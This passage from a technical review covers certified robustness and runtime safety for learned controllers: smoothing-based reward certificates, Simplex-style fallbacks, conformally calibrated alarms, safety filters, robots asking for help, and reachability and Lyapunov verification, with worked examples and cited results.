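Here J is the return of a noisy episode without an attack, E is the average over such episodes, and f*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over all y > 0. A poor choice of ν and η loosens the bound but never invalidates it. Mu and colleagues therefore use 1,000 episodes to choose them and another 10,000 to estimate the average, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence.

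The quality of the bound depends on the choice of f. For B = σ, for example, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or 0.383, so an agent with a 95% chance of winning without an attack is guaranteed at least a 57% chance under attack. The hockey-stick divergence limits how far the probability of a set of episodes under attack can exceed λ times its probability without the attack. With the best λ, it guarantees 74%, the same as the policy smoothing formula.

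In cartpole and Freeway, Mu and colleagues obtained higher guarantees than policy smoothing, especially in Freeway and with larger budgets. They argue that dividing the return into thresholds loses information, but with exact probabilities and a fine enough division, policy smoothing already gives the best bound that can be derived from the distribution of clean returns alone. A one-step game can reach this bound. If its return decreases steadily as the first number in the noisy observation rises, raising that number by B produces the worst case for every threshold at once. The gains must therefore come from avoiding a coarse division or from handling sampling error better, which fits the calculation for 21 rounds.

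Mu and colleagues also offer a certificate for perturbations with a limited ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. It uses the total variation distance, which they give as 2Φ(B/2σ² − 1). That formula is wrong, because it is not zero when B is zero. Li and colleagues give the correct form, 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. The ℓ1 certificate adds little in either form, because a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, so policy smoothing already covers the same attacks. In the example, policy smoothing guarantees 74%, while the ℓ1 certificate guarantees 57%.

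A more useful extension covers an adversary that changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. The adversary may replace only a limited number of actions. The agent defends itself by taking a bad action with a small probability at each step, which plays the same role as noise in the observation. In cartpole, raising this probability made the agent more robust to these attacks.

### Is the first-step restriction proved or assumed?

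Mu et al. and Li et al. both calculate the divergence as if the adversary used its whole budget on the first observation. Given that observation, the rest of the episode follows the same probabilities with or without the attack, so the divergence between the two distributions of episodes reduces to the divergence between two Gaussians.

Neither paper proves that this covers attacks at later steps. Mu and colleagues adopt the restriction to simplify their analysis and cite policy smoothing. Li and colleagues call it an assumption and justify it by noting that the first perturbation affects all later observations and actions. That argument is too weak. If an agent's return depended only on its last decision, and that decision only on its last observation, a perturbation at the first step would not change the return, while one at the last step could greatly reduce it.

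The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma supplies the missing proof when the noise is Gaussian and the attack's ℓ2 norm is bounded. It bounds how much any adaptive attack can change the probability of any set of episodes, and the hockey-stick and total variation divergences depend only on these changes. The ℓ1 certificates are also valid, because an ℓ1 bound implies the same ℓ2 bound. The lemma does not cover attacks on actions, which involve a different kind of noise.

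### Certificates for a risk-averse user

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify the exponential utility of the return R,

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

where a negative β represents risk aversion. When β is close to zero, U is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance, so a risk-averse user gives up some average return for less variation. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With β = −3, however, its utility is only 0.64, so a risk-averse user would prefer the first. The certificate adapts the method of Mu and colleagues by replacing each return with its exponential.

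The experiments use one β for training and another for evaluation. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad, the guarantees improved as Li and colleagues lowered the training β from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8. The pattern was similar whether they certified the average return or a risk-averse utility, so even a user who cares only about the average may benefit from risk-averse training.

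A machine maintenance problem shows why this can happen. Wear runs from 0 to 10, and maintenance costs 2, but once wear reaches 9, a repair is compulsory and costs 5. The best policy maintains the machine when wear exceeds a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Li and colleagues explain that the agent is then more likely to make the same decision when the wear reading is wrong. A lower threshold also leaves a safety margin. If readings are too low by 2, a policy with a threshold of 7 doesn't act before true wear reaches 9, when repair is compulsory, while one with a threshold of 5 acts once true wear exceeds 7. An agent that is too risk-averse maintains the machine so often that its guaranteed return declines.

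The gains were largest for large perturbation budgets, where the evidence is weaker. In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the budgets went up to 1, or 20 standard deviations. At a budget of 10 standard deviations, an attack in the least favorable environment can make an outcome that normally occurs once in a million episodes almost certain. A valid bound has to allow for such outcomes, but they are too rare to observe in any practical number of simulated episodes.

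### What the agent can do with the certificate

Reward certificates take many episodes to compute. At the speeds Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 episodes played one after another take about four hours in Freeway and 11 to 13 hours in full Pong. Each new policy or noise level requires a new set of episodes. The guarantee applies to the environment that generated the episodes, so a simulator has to match the environment where the agent will operate.

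Unlike CARRL, a smoothed agent does not use its certificate to choose actions, so it acts the same way whether the certificate is strong or weak. Because the guarantee covers a whole episode, or an average over many, it cannot be used to detect that the current decision is dangerous or to determine when the agent should stop and ask for help.

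## Handing control to a fallback or a person

Only a flag can warn about the current decision, but it does not supply an alternative action. The maximin rule chooses one using the network's own Q-values, which is reasonable when the network is accurate and only the observation is in doubt. In a situation unlike the training data, the values of all actions are suspect, including that of the action that looks safest. For the robot approaching an obstacle, a possible error of 1.5 in the detour's Q-value was enough to make the detour the wrong choice. The system can instead respond to the flag in a way that does not depend on the network, such as switching to a simpler controller, stopping or handing control to a person.

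### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An unverified complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better. The backup is a simple controller that performs worse but has been proved safe from any state in a known region. At every step, a monitor checks whether the complex controller's next action could take the system out of that region and, if so, switches to the simple controller. Safety then depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex controller can be a neural network with any number of faults.

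The simple controller helps only if it takes over in time. Suppose it is a brake that slows a robot by 1 m/s every second. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 2 meters to stop, so a correct flag raised 1.5 meters from a wall comes too late. For the brake to work from there, the robot must already have slowed to about 1.7 m/s, so the fallback restricts what the agent may do even when nothing is wrong.

Simplex also assumes that the monitor has access to the true state. If a neural network estimates the state from camera images, one bad estimate can cause errors in both the complex controller and the monitor.

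### Keeping a fallback within reach

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a controller for this case. They assume that the camera network may fail by any amount, while a few basic sensors, such as a speed sensor, always stay accurate. The fallback may use only the basic sensors. It has to end in a recovery set, a set of safe states X_R that the system never leaves under a recovery policy π_R:

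f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every allowed disturbance w

Here f gives the next state and g(x) is what the basic sensors measure. For a drone, one such set is the states in which it is on the ground with its motors off, and it does not need to detect obstacles there.

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead with a model of the system, carries out the first action and then plans again. At every step it computes two plans that begin with the same action. One pursues the task, and the other, the fallback plan, reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps for every allowed disturbance and every camera error up to a chosen limit. Since the plans share their first action, the rest of the fallback plan is still available at the next step. If the alarm sounds then, the system follows that plan without the camera. Sinha and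 colleagues proved that the system never violates its safety constraints, provided that a fallback plan exists at the start and the alarm sounds no later than the first camera error beyond the limit.

In one simulation, drones had to cross a road on which they were not allowed to land. One drone slowed down and stayed where it could still land on the near side until it had found a plan for landing on the far side, then crossed. Another looked for a landing plan only after its vision had failed, and it came down on the road. Both drones had a perfect alarm, so the difference came entirely from planning the fallback in advance.

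### Setting an alarm threshold with conformal prediction

Real alarms are imperfect. Many are out-of-distribution monitors, which score how much each input differs from the training data. Sinha and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and does so poorly for unfamiliar images. Its reconstruction error is only a heuristic, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers the alarm.

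Conformal prediction sets such a threshold with a stated error rate. Suppose engineers record the anomaly score at each failure in 99 runs where the camera network failed. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. With the threshold at the fifth-lowest recorded score, the monitor misses the new failure only if that failure's score ranks among the lowest five, which has a 5% chance.

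This argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The network need not be accurate, and the distribution can have any shape. Even a score unrelated to failures would satisfy the guarantee, but the alarm would then also sound at about 95% of ordinary steps.

Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each image resembles the one before. Sinha and colleagues therefore take a single score from each run, at the first step where the camera error exceeds its limit. The safety proof requires an alarm by that step and no later. With n recorded failures and a chosen level δ, the probability of missing a failure is at most

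δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the failures in the recorded runs and those that occur in use. If the two distributions are the same, TV is zero. A guarantee of 5% then takes at least 20 recorded failures, and one of 0.1% takes at least 1,000. With fewer, the only monitor that meets the bound is one that always sounds the alarm.

The tests used a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway, with a network trained on 40,000 camera images from clear mornings. Rain, snow and darkness made the network's estimates unreliable. The fallback was to brake. The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 more, and the rate of missed failures stayed below the bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would otherwise have done so.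 The rest stopped unnecessarily, because a camera error beyond the limit does not always lead to an accident.

### False alarms over an episode

The bound limits missed failures but not false alarms, which become more likely over longer episodes. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would raise at least one in 87% of 200-step episodes (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The controller of Sinha and colleagues cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so all of those episodes would end early. To keep the share at 5%, the monitor could raise a false alarm at only about one step in 3,900.

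The independence assumption usually overstates the problem, because successive observations are alike and false alarms therefore tend to cluster. If the score changed only every 20 steps, a 200-step episode would have ten chances for a false alarm instead of 200, and the share of episodes with at least one would fall to about 10%.

A missing robustness certificate would be a poor alarm by this measure. The BankHeist agent lacked a certificate for 1.6% of its actions, so by the same calculation, 96% of 200-step episodes would have at least one alarm. In RoadRunner, a fallback would take over at more than half of all steps. Many handovers would also achieve little, because certificates in Pong are missing mostly where the choice of action hardly matters.

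A more direct remedy is to calibrate on whole episodes, by recording the highest score in each of many ordinary episodes and setting the threshold so that 95% of new ordinary episodes stay below it throughout. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) considered this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* and found that it sets the threshold too high, so the monitor misses many unfamiliar situations. They chose a weaker guarantee, under which at least 95% of ordinary episodes in their simulated task have alarms at no more than 5% of their steps. This still allows up to ten alarms in a 200-step episode.

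Seo and colleagues bound false alarms, while Sinha and colleagues bound missed failures. Bounding missed failures requires recorded failures, and Seo and colleagues wanted to detect hazards they had no examples of. With a single threshold, lowering one error rate raises the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

### Halting when no action is both safe and confident

The monitor of Seo and colleagues belongs to a safety filter, a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. The filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z changes after each action. It computes a safety value

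V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a, and ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure, such as a fallen tower. V(z) is the lowest margin along the best path the robot can take from z. If it is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure.

World models can be wrong about situations absent from their training data. In a test with a simulated car, the training data contained no examples of the car entering one of the obstacles. The model predicted that the car would jump instantly from there to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive into the obstacle.

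To prevent this, Seo and colleagues train several small networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much their predictions differ. They treat any transition where the difference exceeds the calibrated threshold as a failure, so the filter avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. The filter allows a proposed action if V stays above a small margin afterward, and otherwise substitutes the action that keeps V highest. If the predictions differ too much even for that action, the robot halts and waits for a person.

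Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. Without a filter, the arm failed in 41% of attempts. A filter that ignored uncertainty reduced this to 30%, and the full filter reduced it to 20%. The full filter replaced 38% of the actions, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. On a real arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter and in 82% with the one that ignored uncertainty.

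There is less evidence for the halting rule. Seo and colleagues show that the arm keeps working when a block changes color and halts when the scene looks very different, but they do not measure how often it halts too late or unnecessarily. Their substitute actions also come from a policy trained inside the same world model, so the filter lacks the independently verified controller that Simplex relies on. They state that the filter does not guarantee safety.

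### Wider margins instead of a stop

A false alarm does less harm if the response to it is mild. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) keeps the controller running and increases its safety margin as its perception becomes less certain. The method uses a control barrier function h(x), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set. A filter chooses the control closest to the controller's proposed control, on the condition that h does not fall too fast near the boundary. If the state estimate may be wrong, this condition has to hold with a margin proportional to the possible error.

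To estimate that error, Yun and Azizan divide each of the network's actual errors on familiar data by its uncertainty score and take the largest ratio. When the network is running, they multiply this ratio by the current score. If the ratio is 0.04 meters per unit, a score of 10 gives an assumed error of 0.4 meters.

The method was tested on a simulated race car with a laser scanner. The car's network had learned to locate small round obstacles, but the test obstacles were large squares, triangles and stars. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs per filter. One version of the method takes its uncertainty score from a single network, and the other from disagreement among an ensemble of networks.

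| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from a single network | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was better at telling unfamiliar obstacles from familiar ones, but it made the car much less useful. Its scores rose so steeply on unfamiliar obstacles that the margin left the car no way past them. CARRL froze in the same way when ε_rob was large. Accuracy at detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will behave.

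The 1,000 runs without a collision are strong evidence of safety around these obstacles, since they put the true collision rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. They are not proof, because the ratio comes from familiar data and is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. In the single-network version, the true distance to the obstacle lay within the assumed error only 21% of the time, so the car avoided collisions even though its error bound was usually wrong.

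### Finding somewhere safe to go

Stopping can itself be dangerous. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that brakes in a fast lane may cause a crash. Sinha and colleagues therefore require a recovery set, but an engineer has to define it in advance, which is difficult for a robot working in unmapped places.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses large AI models to propose the fallbacks. Its system, FORTRESS, starts from a general strategy such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a model that handles both images and text marks suitable places in the camera image, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists things that could go wrong, such as high temperature or injury to a worker. The system treats a place as unsafe if its description is close enough to one of these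 dangers, as judged by a conformal threshold. For a walking robot on a construction site, for example, a ladder is acceptable unless a person is on it.

The drone does the slow computation before the alarm. Its onboard computer took about 6 seconds to find landing places, 4 to 16 seconds to list dangers, and another 4 to 5 seconds to calibrate the thresholds. After an alarm, the system only has to check places against the stored dangers, which takes 0.01 seconds, and plan a path, which takes 1.3 seconds on average. A drone flying at 5 m/s covers more than 6 meters in that time, so it still needs free space ahead when the alarm sounds.

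FORTRESS assumes that a separate monitor raises the alarm. FORTRESS can also misjudge what is safe. On data from the walking robot, its average accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes was 90% with the best text model and 66% with another. The image model also sometimes proposed landing places near people or cars. The path planner rejects places that it recognizes as unsafe and tries the next one, but if it misjudges a place, it can accept an unsafe one or reject a safe one.

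### Asking a person

A robot that can safely wait can instead ask a person what to do. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each option, and the robot keeps those above a threshold. If one remains, the robot acts on it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

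The threshold comes from cases in which people have marked the correct option. For each case, Ren and colleagues compute one minus the model's confidence in the correct option, then sort these values from smallest to largest. With N cases and an allowed error rate ε, they take the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and keep every option whose confidence is at least one minus that value. For N = 19 and ε = 0.1, this is the 18th value. A new case's value is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions in the sorted order, so the correct option is in the set with probability at least 90%.

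That probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set may be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 calibration cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so they can be 99% confident that the chosen rate holds for their set. To guarantee a rate of 85%, they aim for about 89%.

| Task | Guaranteed rate | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Completed without ever asking |
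|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials | 38% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 51% |

The plans met the guarantee in both tasks. The completion rate in the kitchen fell short of 85% because the guarantee covers the choice of step, not whether the arm carries it out. In the sorting task, the robot had to ask for help at 58% of steps to reach a success rate of 75%. The guarantee still holds with a poor language model, but only because the robot asks more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two options on the list, the robot would have asked in 86% of the kitchen trials.

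Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. They can also ignore how long the answer takes, since nothing happens while a robot arm waits beside a table. But a person who needs five seconds to understand the situation cannot help a vehicle that will crash in two. The usual solution is to run the automatic fallback first and ask the person afterward. Ganai and colleagues, for example, list waiting for human intervention as one purpose of a fallback location. The person then decides whether and how to resume the task, and safety no longer depends on a quick reaction.

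### Whether a flag finds the decisions that need help

Handing over control is useful only if the fallback or person does better than the agent would. In October 2026, Keller, Bloße and colleagues tested handovers in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, using policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They compared each starting situation with the policy's training demonstrations and handed the least familiar situations to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. They scored the choice of situations on a scale where random choice gets 0 and perfect hindsight gets 1.

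Across ten simulated household tasks, the flag's best score was 0.51, while simply counting the training demonstrations for each task scored 0.52. Within a single task, the flag's best score was only 0.11. It could therefore be used to identify tasks the policy had hardly practiced, but it was little help in identifying which attempts at a task would benefit from help. Much of the difference between attempts was random, since the same start could lead to success or failure, and no flag could have predicted that part.

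The flag did better, reaching 0.46 within tasks, when Keller and colleagues altered the inputs, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction. The stronger policy had trained on these alterations, and with the wrist camera blacked out it succeeded in 50% of attempts while the weaker policy always failed. But when an obstruction hid most of the target object, the stronger policy did worse than the weaker one by 9 percentage points. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty score but didn't reduce success. So an unfamiliar input is often harmless, and sometimes the supervisor is no better prepared for it.

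Keller and colleagues tested only handovers that took place before the task began. Taking over halfway, with an object already in the gripper, may be harder.

### When the agent's actions change the data

Conformal guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases, but an agent's actions affect which cases it meets. A robot that puts an object in the wrong place may next face a scene that never occurred during calibration. A new fallback or filter also changes which cases the agent meets, even if the environment stays the same.

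Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating on entire sequences in which every action was correct. They score each sequence by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct option at any step, and use the resulting threshold at every step. The robot then stays on a correct sequence until the correct option first drops out of its set. The run counts as a failure from that point, so later steps need not resemble the calibration data. A 95% guarantee calibrated this way covers all the steps together, whereas a separate 95% guarantee for each step could fall to 60% over ten steps. However, the threshold is lower, so more options stay in the set and the robot asks more questions.

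The method of Sinha and colleagues uses the same idea, because it covers each run only up to the first camera failure. They also record the calibration runs with the controller they later deploy, using the true state to trigger the fallback at the right moment. As long as the environment does not change, calibration and deployment runs then follow the same distribution up to the first failure, so TV is zero.

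Neither method helps if the environment changes. Suppose 20% of the failures in use come from a cause that never occurred during calibration, such as glare from a wet runway. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and the guaranteed limit on missed failures rises from 5% to 25%. Even without such a change, the guarantee is an average over all failures. If snow caused 5% of them, the monitor could miss every failure in snow and still meet the 5% limit.

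An adversary can do more damage because it does not draw its inputs from a fixed distribution. It can search for an image that misleads the camera network but still gets a low anomaly score, just as attacks on classifiers can manipulate uncertainty estimates. TV may then be close to 1, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. If the system instead raises a flag whenever a robustness certificate is missing, the attacker cannot suppress that flag, provided that the perturbation stays within the set. However, this method raises many false alarms, which a fallback can tolerate only if the agent can resume its task afterward.

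## Verifying the controller together with its environment

Besides using a fallback while the system is running, engineers can check before deployment whether the controller could ever lead the system into danger, provided they know how the environment responds to each action. Control engineers treat safety as a property of the whole loop, in which the controller acts, the environment changes and the controller observes the result. A robustness certificate for the network alone cannot establish this, because a controller whose actions never change under attack can still steer into a wall. Robustness isn't necessary for safety either, since a controller that reacts to every small sensor error might never come near a wall.

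*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the feedback loop between the controller and its environment with the same bound propagation that CARRL applies to Q-values.

### Passing a set of states around the loop

The reachable set at step t contains every state the system could be in after t steps from a given set of starting states. To prove safety, one computes a set that contains the reachable set at each step and checks that none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region. To prove that the system reaches a goal, one checks that the last set lies entirely inside the goal region. Computing larger sets than necessary keeps the proofs valid, but it can make these checks fail even when the system is safe or reaches the goal.

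Everett and colleagues start with linear dynamics:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + c + ω_t, where u_t = π(Cx_t + ν_t)

Here ω is a disturbance to the motion and ν is the sensor error, both within known limits. Bound propagation encloses the controller's output between two linear functions of the observation. Substituting these for π makes each limit on the next state a linear function of the current state, M·x + n, where n includes the worst disturbance and sensor error. If the current set is a ball, the dual-norm formula from CARRL gives the maximum and minimum over it. The resulting box is the starting set for the next step.

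The boxes contain every state that any sequence of allowed sensor errors could produce. The proof therefore covers an adversary who perturbs every observation and plans ahead, and it holds even if the perturbations change the controller's actions.

### Two steps of a small example

Suppose a robot has to stop at a line in front of a wall. Let x be the remaining distance to the line in meters, with negative values once the robot has passed the line, and let the wall be at x = −1.2. At each step, the controller moves the robot forward by u = 0.5 ReLU(x), so the next value of x is x − u. The robot covers half the remaining distance, or stays where it is if it has passed the line. The initial value of x is between −1 and 1.

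The simplest method bounds the controller and the motion separately. The move u is between 0 and 0.5, so this method places the next position between −1.5 and 1 and cannot rule out a collision. The lower bound is too low because it combines the position −1 with a move of 0.5, which the controller makes only at x = 1.

Analyzing them together keeps the link between position and move. Over the starting set, the ReLU lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5(x + 1), so

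0.75x − 0.25 ≤ x − 0.5 ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75x

and the next position is between −1 and 0.75. In the second step, the lines have a slope of 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43, and the position is between −1 and 0.59.

| Method | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and motion separately | −1.5 to 1 | −2 to 1 |
| Together | −1 to 0.75 | −1 to 0.59 |
| Together, starting set split at 0 | −1 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.25 |
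| Exact | −1 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.25 |

Without splitting, the joint method puts the upper end 0.25 too high after one step and 0.34 too high after two. The error grows because the second step starts from a set that is already too large. Splitting the starting set at 0 removes the error, since the ReLU is then inactive in one half and active in the other. In a larger network, the cuts will not fall where every ReLU switches. They still help because they narrow the ReLUs' input intervals, and the gap between a ReLU and its bounding lines is at most a quarter of the width of its input interval.

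If the sensor could misreport x by up to 0.2 at every step, the exact range after one step would be −1 to 0.6. The errors change how far the robot moves from most positions, but cannot bring it closer to the wall than −1.

### Keeping the sets small over many steps

Early closed-loop methods often produced sets far larger than the true ones, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Everett and colleagues measured this excess over five steps on a system with two state variables, position and velocity, and a controller with two layers of five neurons. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one. A semidefinite program is a slower kind of optimization that gives tighter bounds.

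| Method | Computing time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and motion separately | 0.02 s | 654,556 |
| Together, linear bounds | 0.02 s | 1,590 |
| Together, linear bounds, 16 pieces | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Together, semidefinite program | 43 s | 207 |
| Together, semidefinite program, 16 pieces | 670 s | 12 |

With linear bounds, splitting the starting set into 16 pieces took about 16 times as long and reduced the error by a factor of 47. At an error of 34, each side of the box is still about six times too long.

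The method also handled larger systems. For a quadrotor with six state variables, it computed 12 steps of flight in 0.11 seconds, accounting for sensor errors and disturbances. For a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables, it took 25 seconds. Splitting is much harder with so many variables, because cutting each of d variables into k parts gives kᵈ pieces, or 4,096 for six variables cut into four parts each.

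Errors also build up because each new box discards the relationships between variables. Everett and colleagues suggested computing several steps at once. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this by joining all the steps into one computation, so the bounds on a late state still depend on the starting state. The method encloses nonlinear motion between linear functions, as other verifiers do for ReLUs. If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm can split a neuron or the range of a state variable at any step. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools.

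Another approach works backward from the unsafe region to find every state from which the controller would lead the system there. This is difficult because a ReLU that returns zero could have received any negative number, so the set of possible inputs may be unbounded. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) avoids the problem by using forward bounds on the network to enclose the dangerous states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis.

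One can also simplify the controller by coarsely rounding its inputs. Every state in a cell then gets the same action, so there is no need to bound the network over that cell. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes that coarse rounding often reduces performance only slightly in standard control tasks. Its method uses failed proofs to determine how to repair the controller.

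### Safety without a time limit

A proof for 20 steps covers only those steps, but in the example with the wall, checking one step is enough to prove safety for all of them. Every position between −1 and 1 leads to one between −1 and 0.75, which is inside the starting set. The same argument therefore applies to every later step, and the robot never hits the wall. Control engineers call such a set invariant. Bounding the controller and the motion separately would not have shown this, because the resulting range extends to −1.5, which is outside the starting set.

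A barrier certificate describes an invariant set with a function h that meets three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state
- if h(x_t) ≥ 0, then h(x_{t+1}) ≥ 0

For the robot, h(x) = x + 1 works. The safety filter in ATOM-CBF evaluates a similar function at each step while the system runs, whereas a verifier checks these conditions once over a whole region.

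A Lyapunov function V also proves that the system settles at a target state x*. It has to be zero at x* and positive everywhere else, and it has to shrink at every step:

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x_t)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value.

Most controllers can achieve this only near the target. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box B around the target and certify the states in B where V is below a limit ρ. For every state x_t in B, the verifier has to prove at least one of two things:

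- V(x_t) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the certified region
- V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x_t), and x_{t+1} is also in B

From a certified state, V decreases, so it stays below ρ, and the next state is still in B. The system therefore never leaves the certified region, and V approaches zero.

Earlier methods required V to shrink everywhere in the box B and then certified only the largest region of the form V < c that fit inside it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional system in which both coordinates shrink by 10% at each step, and V is the squared distance from zero. V shrinks by 19% per step, so their method certifies the whole square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. The earlier methods certify only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the ball would fill 8% of the box.

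### Checking the conditions with a neural network verifier

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the motion and the Lyapunov function as one large computation. It bounds V(x_{t+1}) − (1 − κ)V(x_t), V(x_t) and the next state over the box. If it cannot prove either alternative, it splits the box into smaller ones and tries again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

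Verification is hardest near the target, where both V and its change approach zero, so bounds that are even slightly loose cannot show that V is shrinking. In one example, Li, Zhong and colleagues allow a tolerance of 0.000001, with κ = 0.1. Strictly, this proves only that V falls to about 0.00001, the tolerance divided by κ.

Yang and colleagues trained the controllers and Lyapunov functions together. During training, they used gradient-based attacks to find states that violated the conditions, and ran the slower verifier only at the end. The table gives the largest deviation from the target that the box B allows in each variable, with angles in radians.

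| Task | Variables | Half-widths of the box B | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 12, 12 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 3, 3 | 39 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 0.75, 0.75, π/2, 4, 4, 3 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, only the angle observed | 4 | 0.4π, 0.4π, 0.1π, 0.1π | 94 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.1, 0.2π, 0.2, 0.2π, 0.05, 0.1π, 0.1, 0.1π | 8.9 hours |

Both quadrotors move in a vertical plane. In the last two tasks, a second network estimates the state, and its estimation errors make up half of the variables. The controllers had only two to four layers of eight neurons each, yet the time rose from seconds to hours as the number of variables increased.

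The lidar certificate allows the initial state estimate to be wrong but assumes that every lidar reading is exact, so it doesn't cover observation attacks. One could add a bounded sensor error to the computation, but the guarantee would be weaker. If the error could raise V by up to e at each step, the certificate would guarantee only that V settles at or below about e/κ, which would have to be less than ρ.

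The same kind of verifier can check barrier certificates. Many earlier methods rely on SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that decide whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that these solvers scale poorly to deep networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports experiments in which bound propagation outperformed SMT solvers and worked with much larger networks.

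Sometimes engineers can prove in advance which actions are safe in each state. The verifier then only has to check that the network always picks one of them. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes one such method, VerSAILLE, whose developers used it to prove safety for an unlimited time in aircraft collision avoidance. In the wall example, the robot stays at or above −1 if it never moves forward by more than x + 1. The verifier can check that 0.5 ReLU(x) ≤ x + 1 for x between −1 and 1 without following the robot's motion.

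### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, compares tools for verifying complete control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the tasks.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
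|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a car | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor holding its height | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The size of the starting set matters as much as the number of variables. In the quadrotor task, each position and velocity can start up to 0.4 from zero. CROWN-Reach needed to split this set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with the range of each variable shrunk a hundredfold. In cartpole, CORA succeeded with each range cut to 40% of its length, which left under 3% of the original volume.

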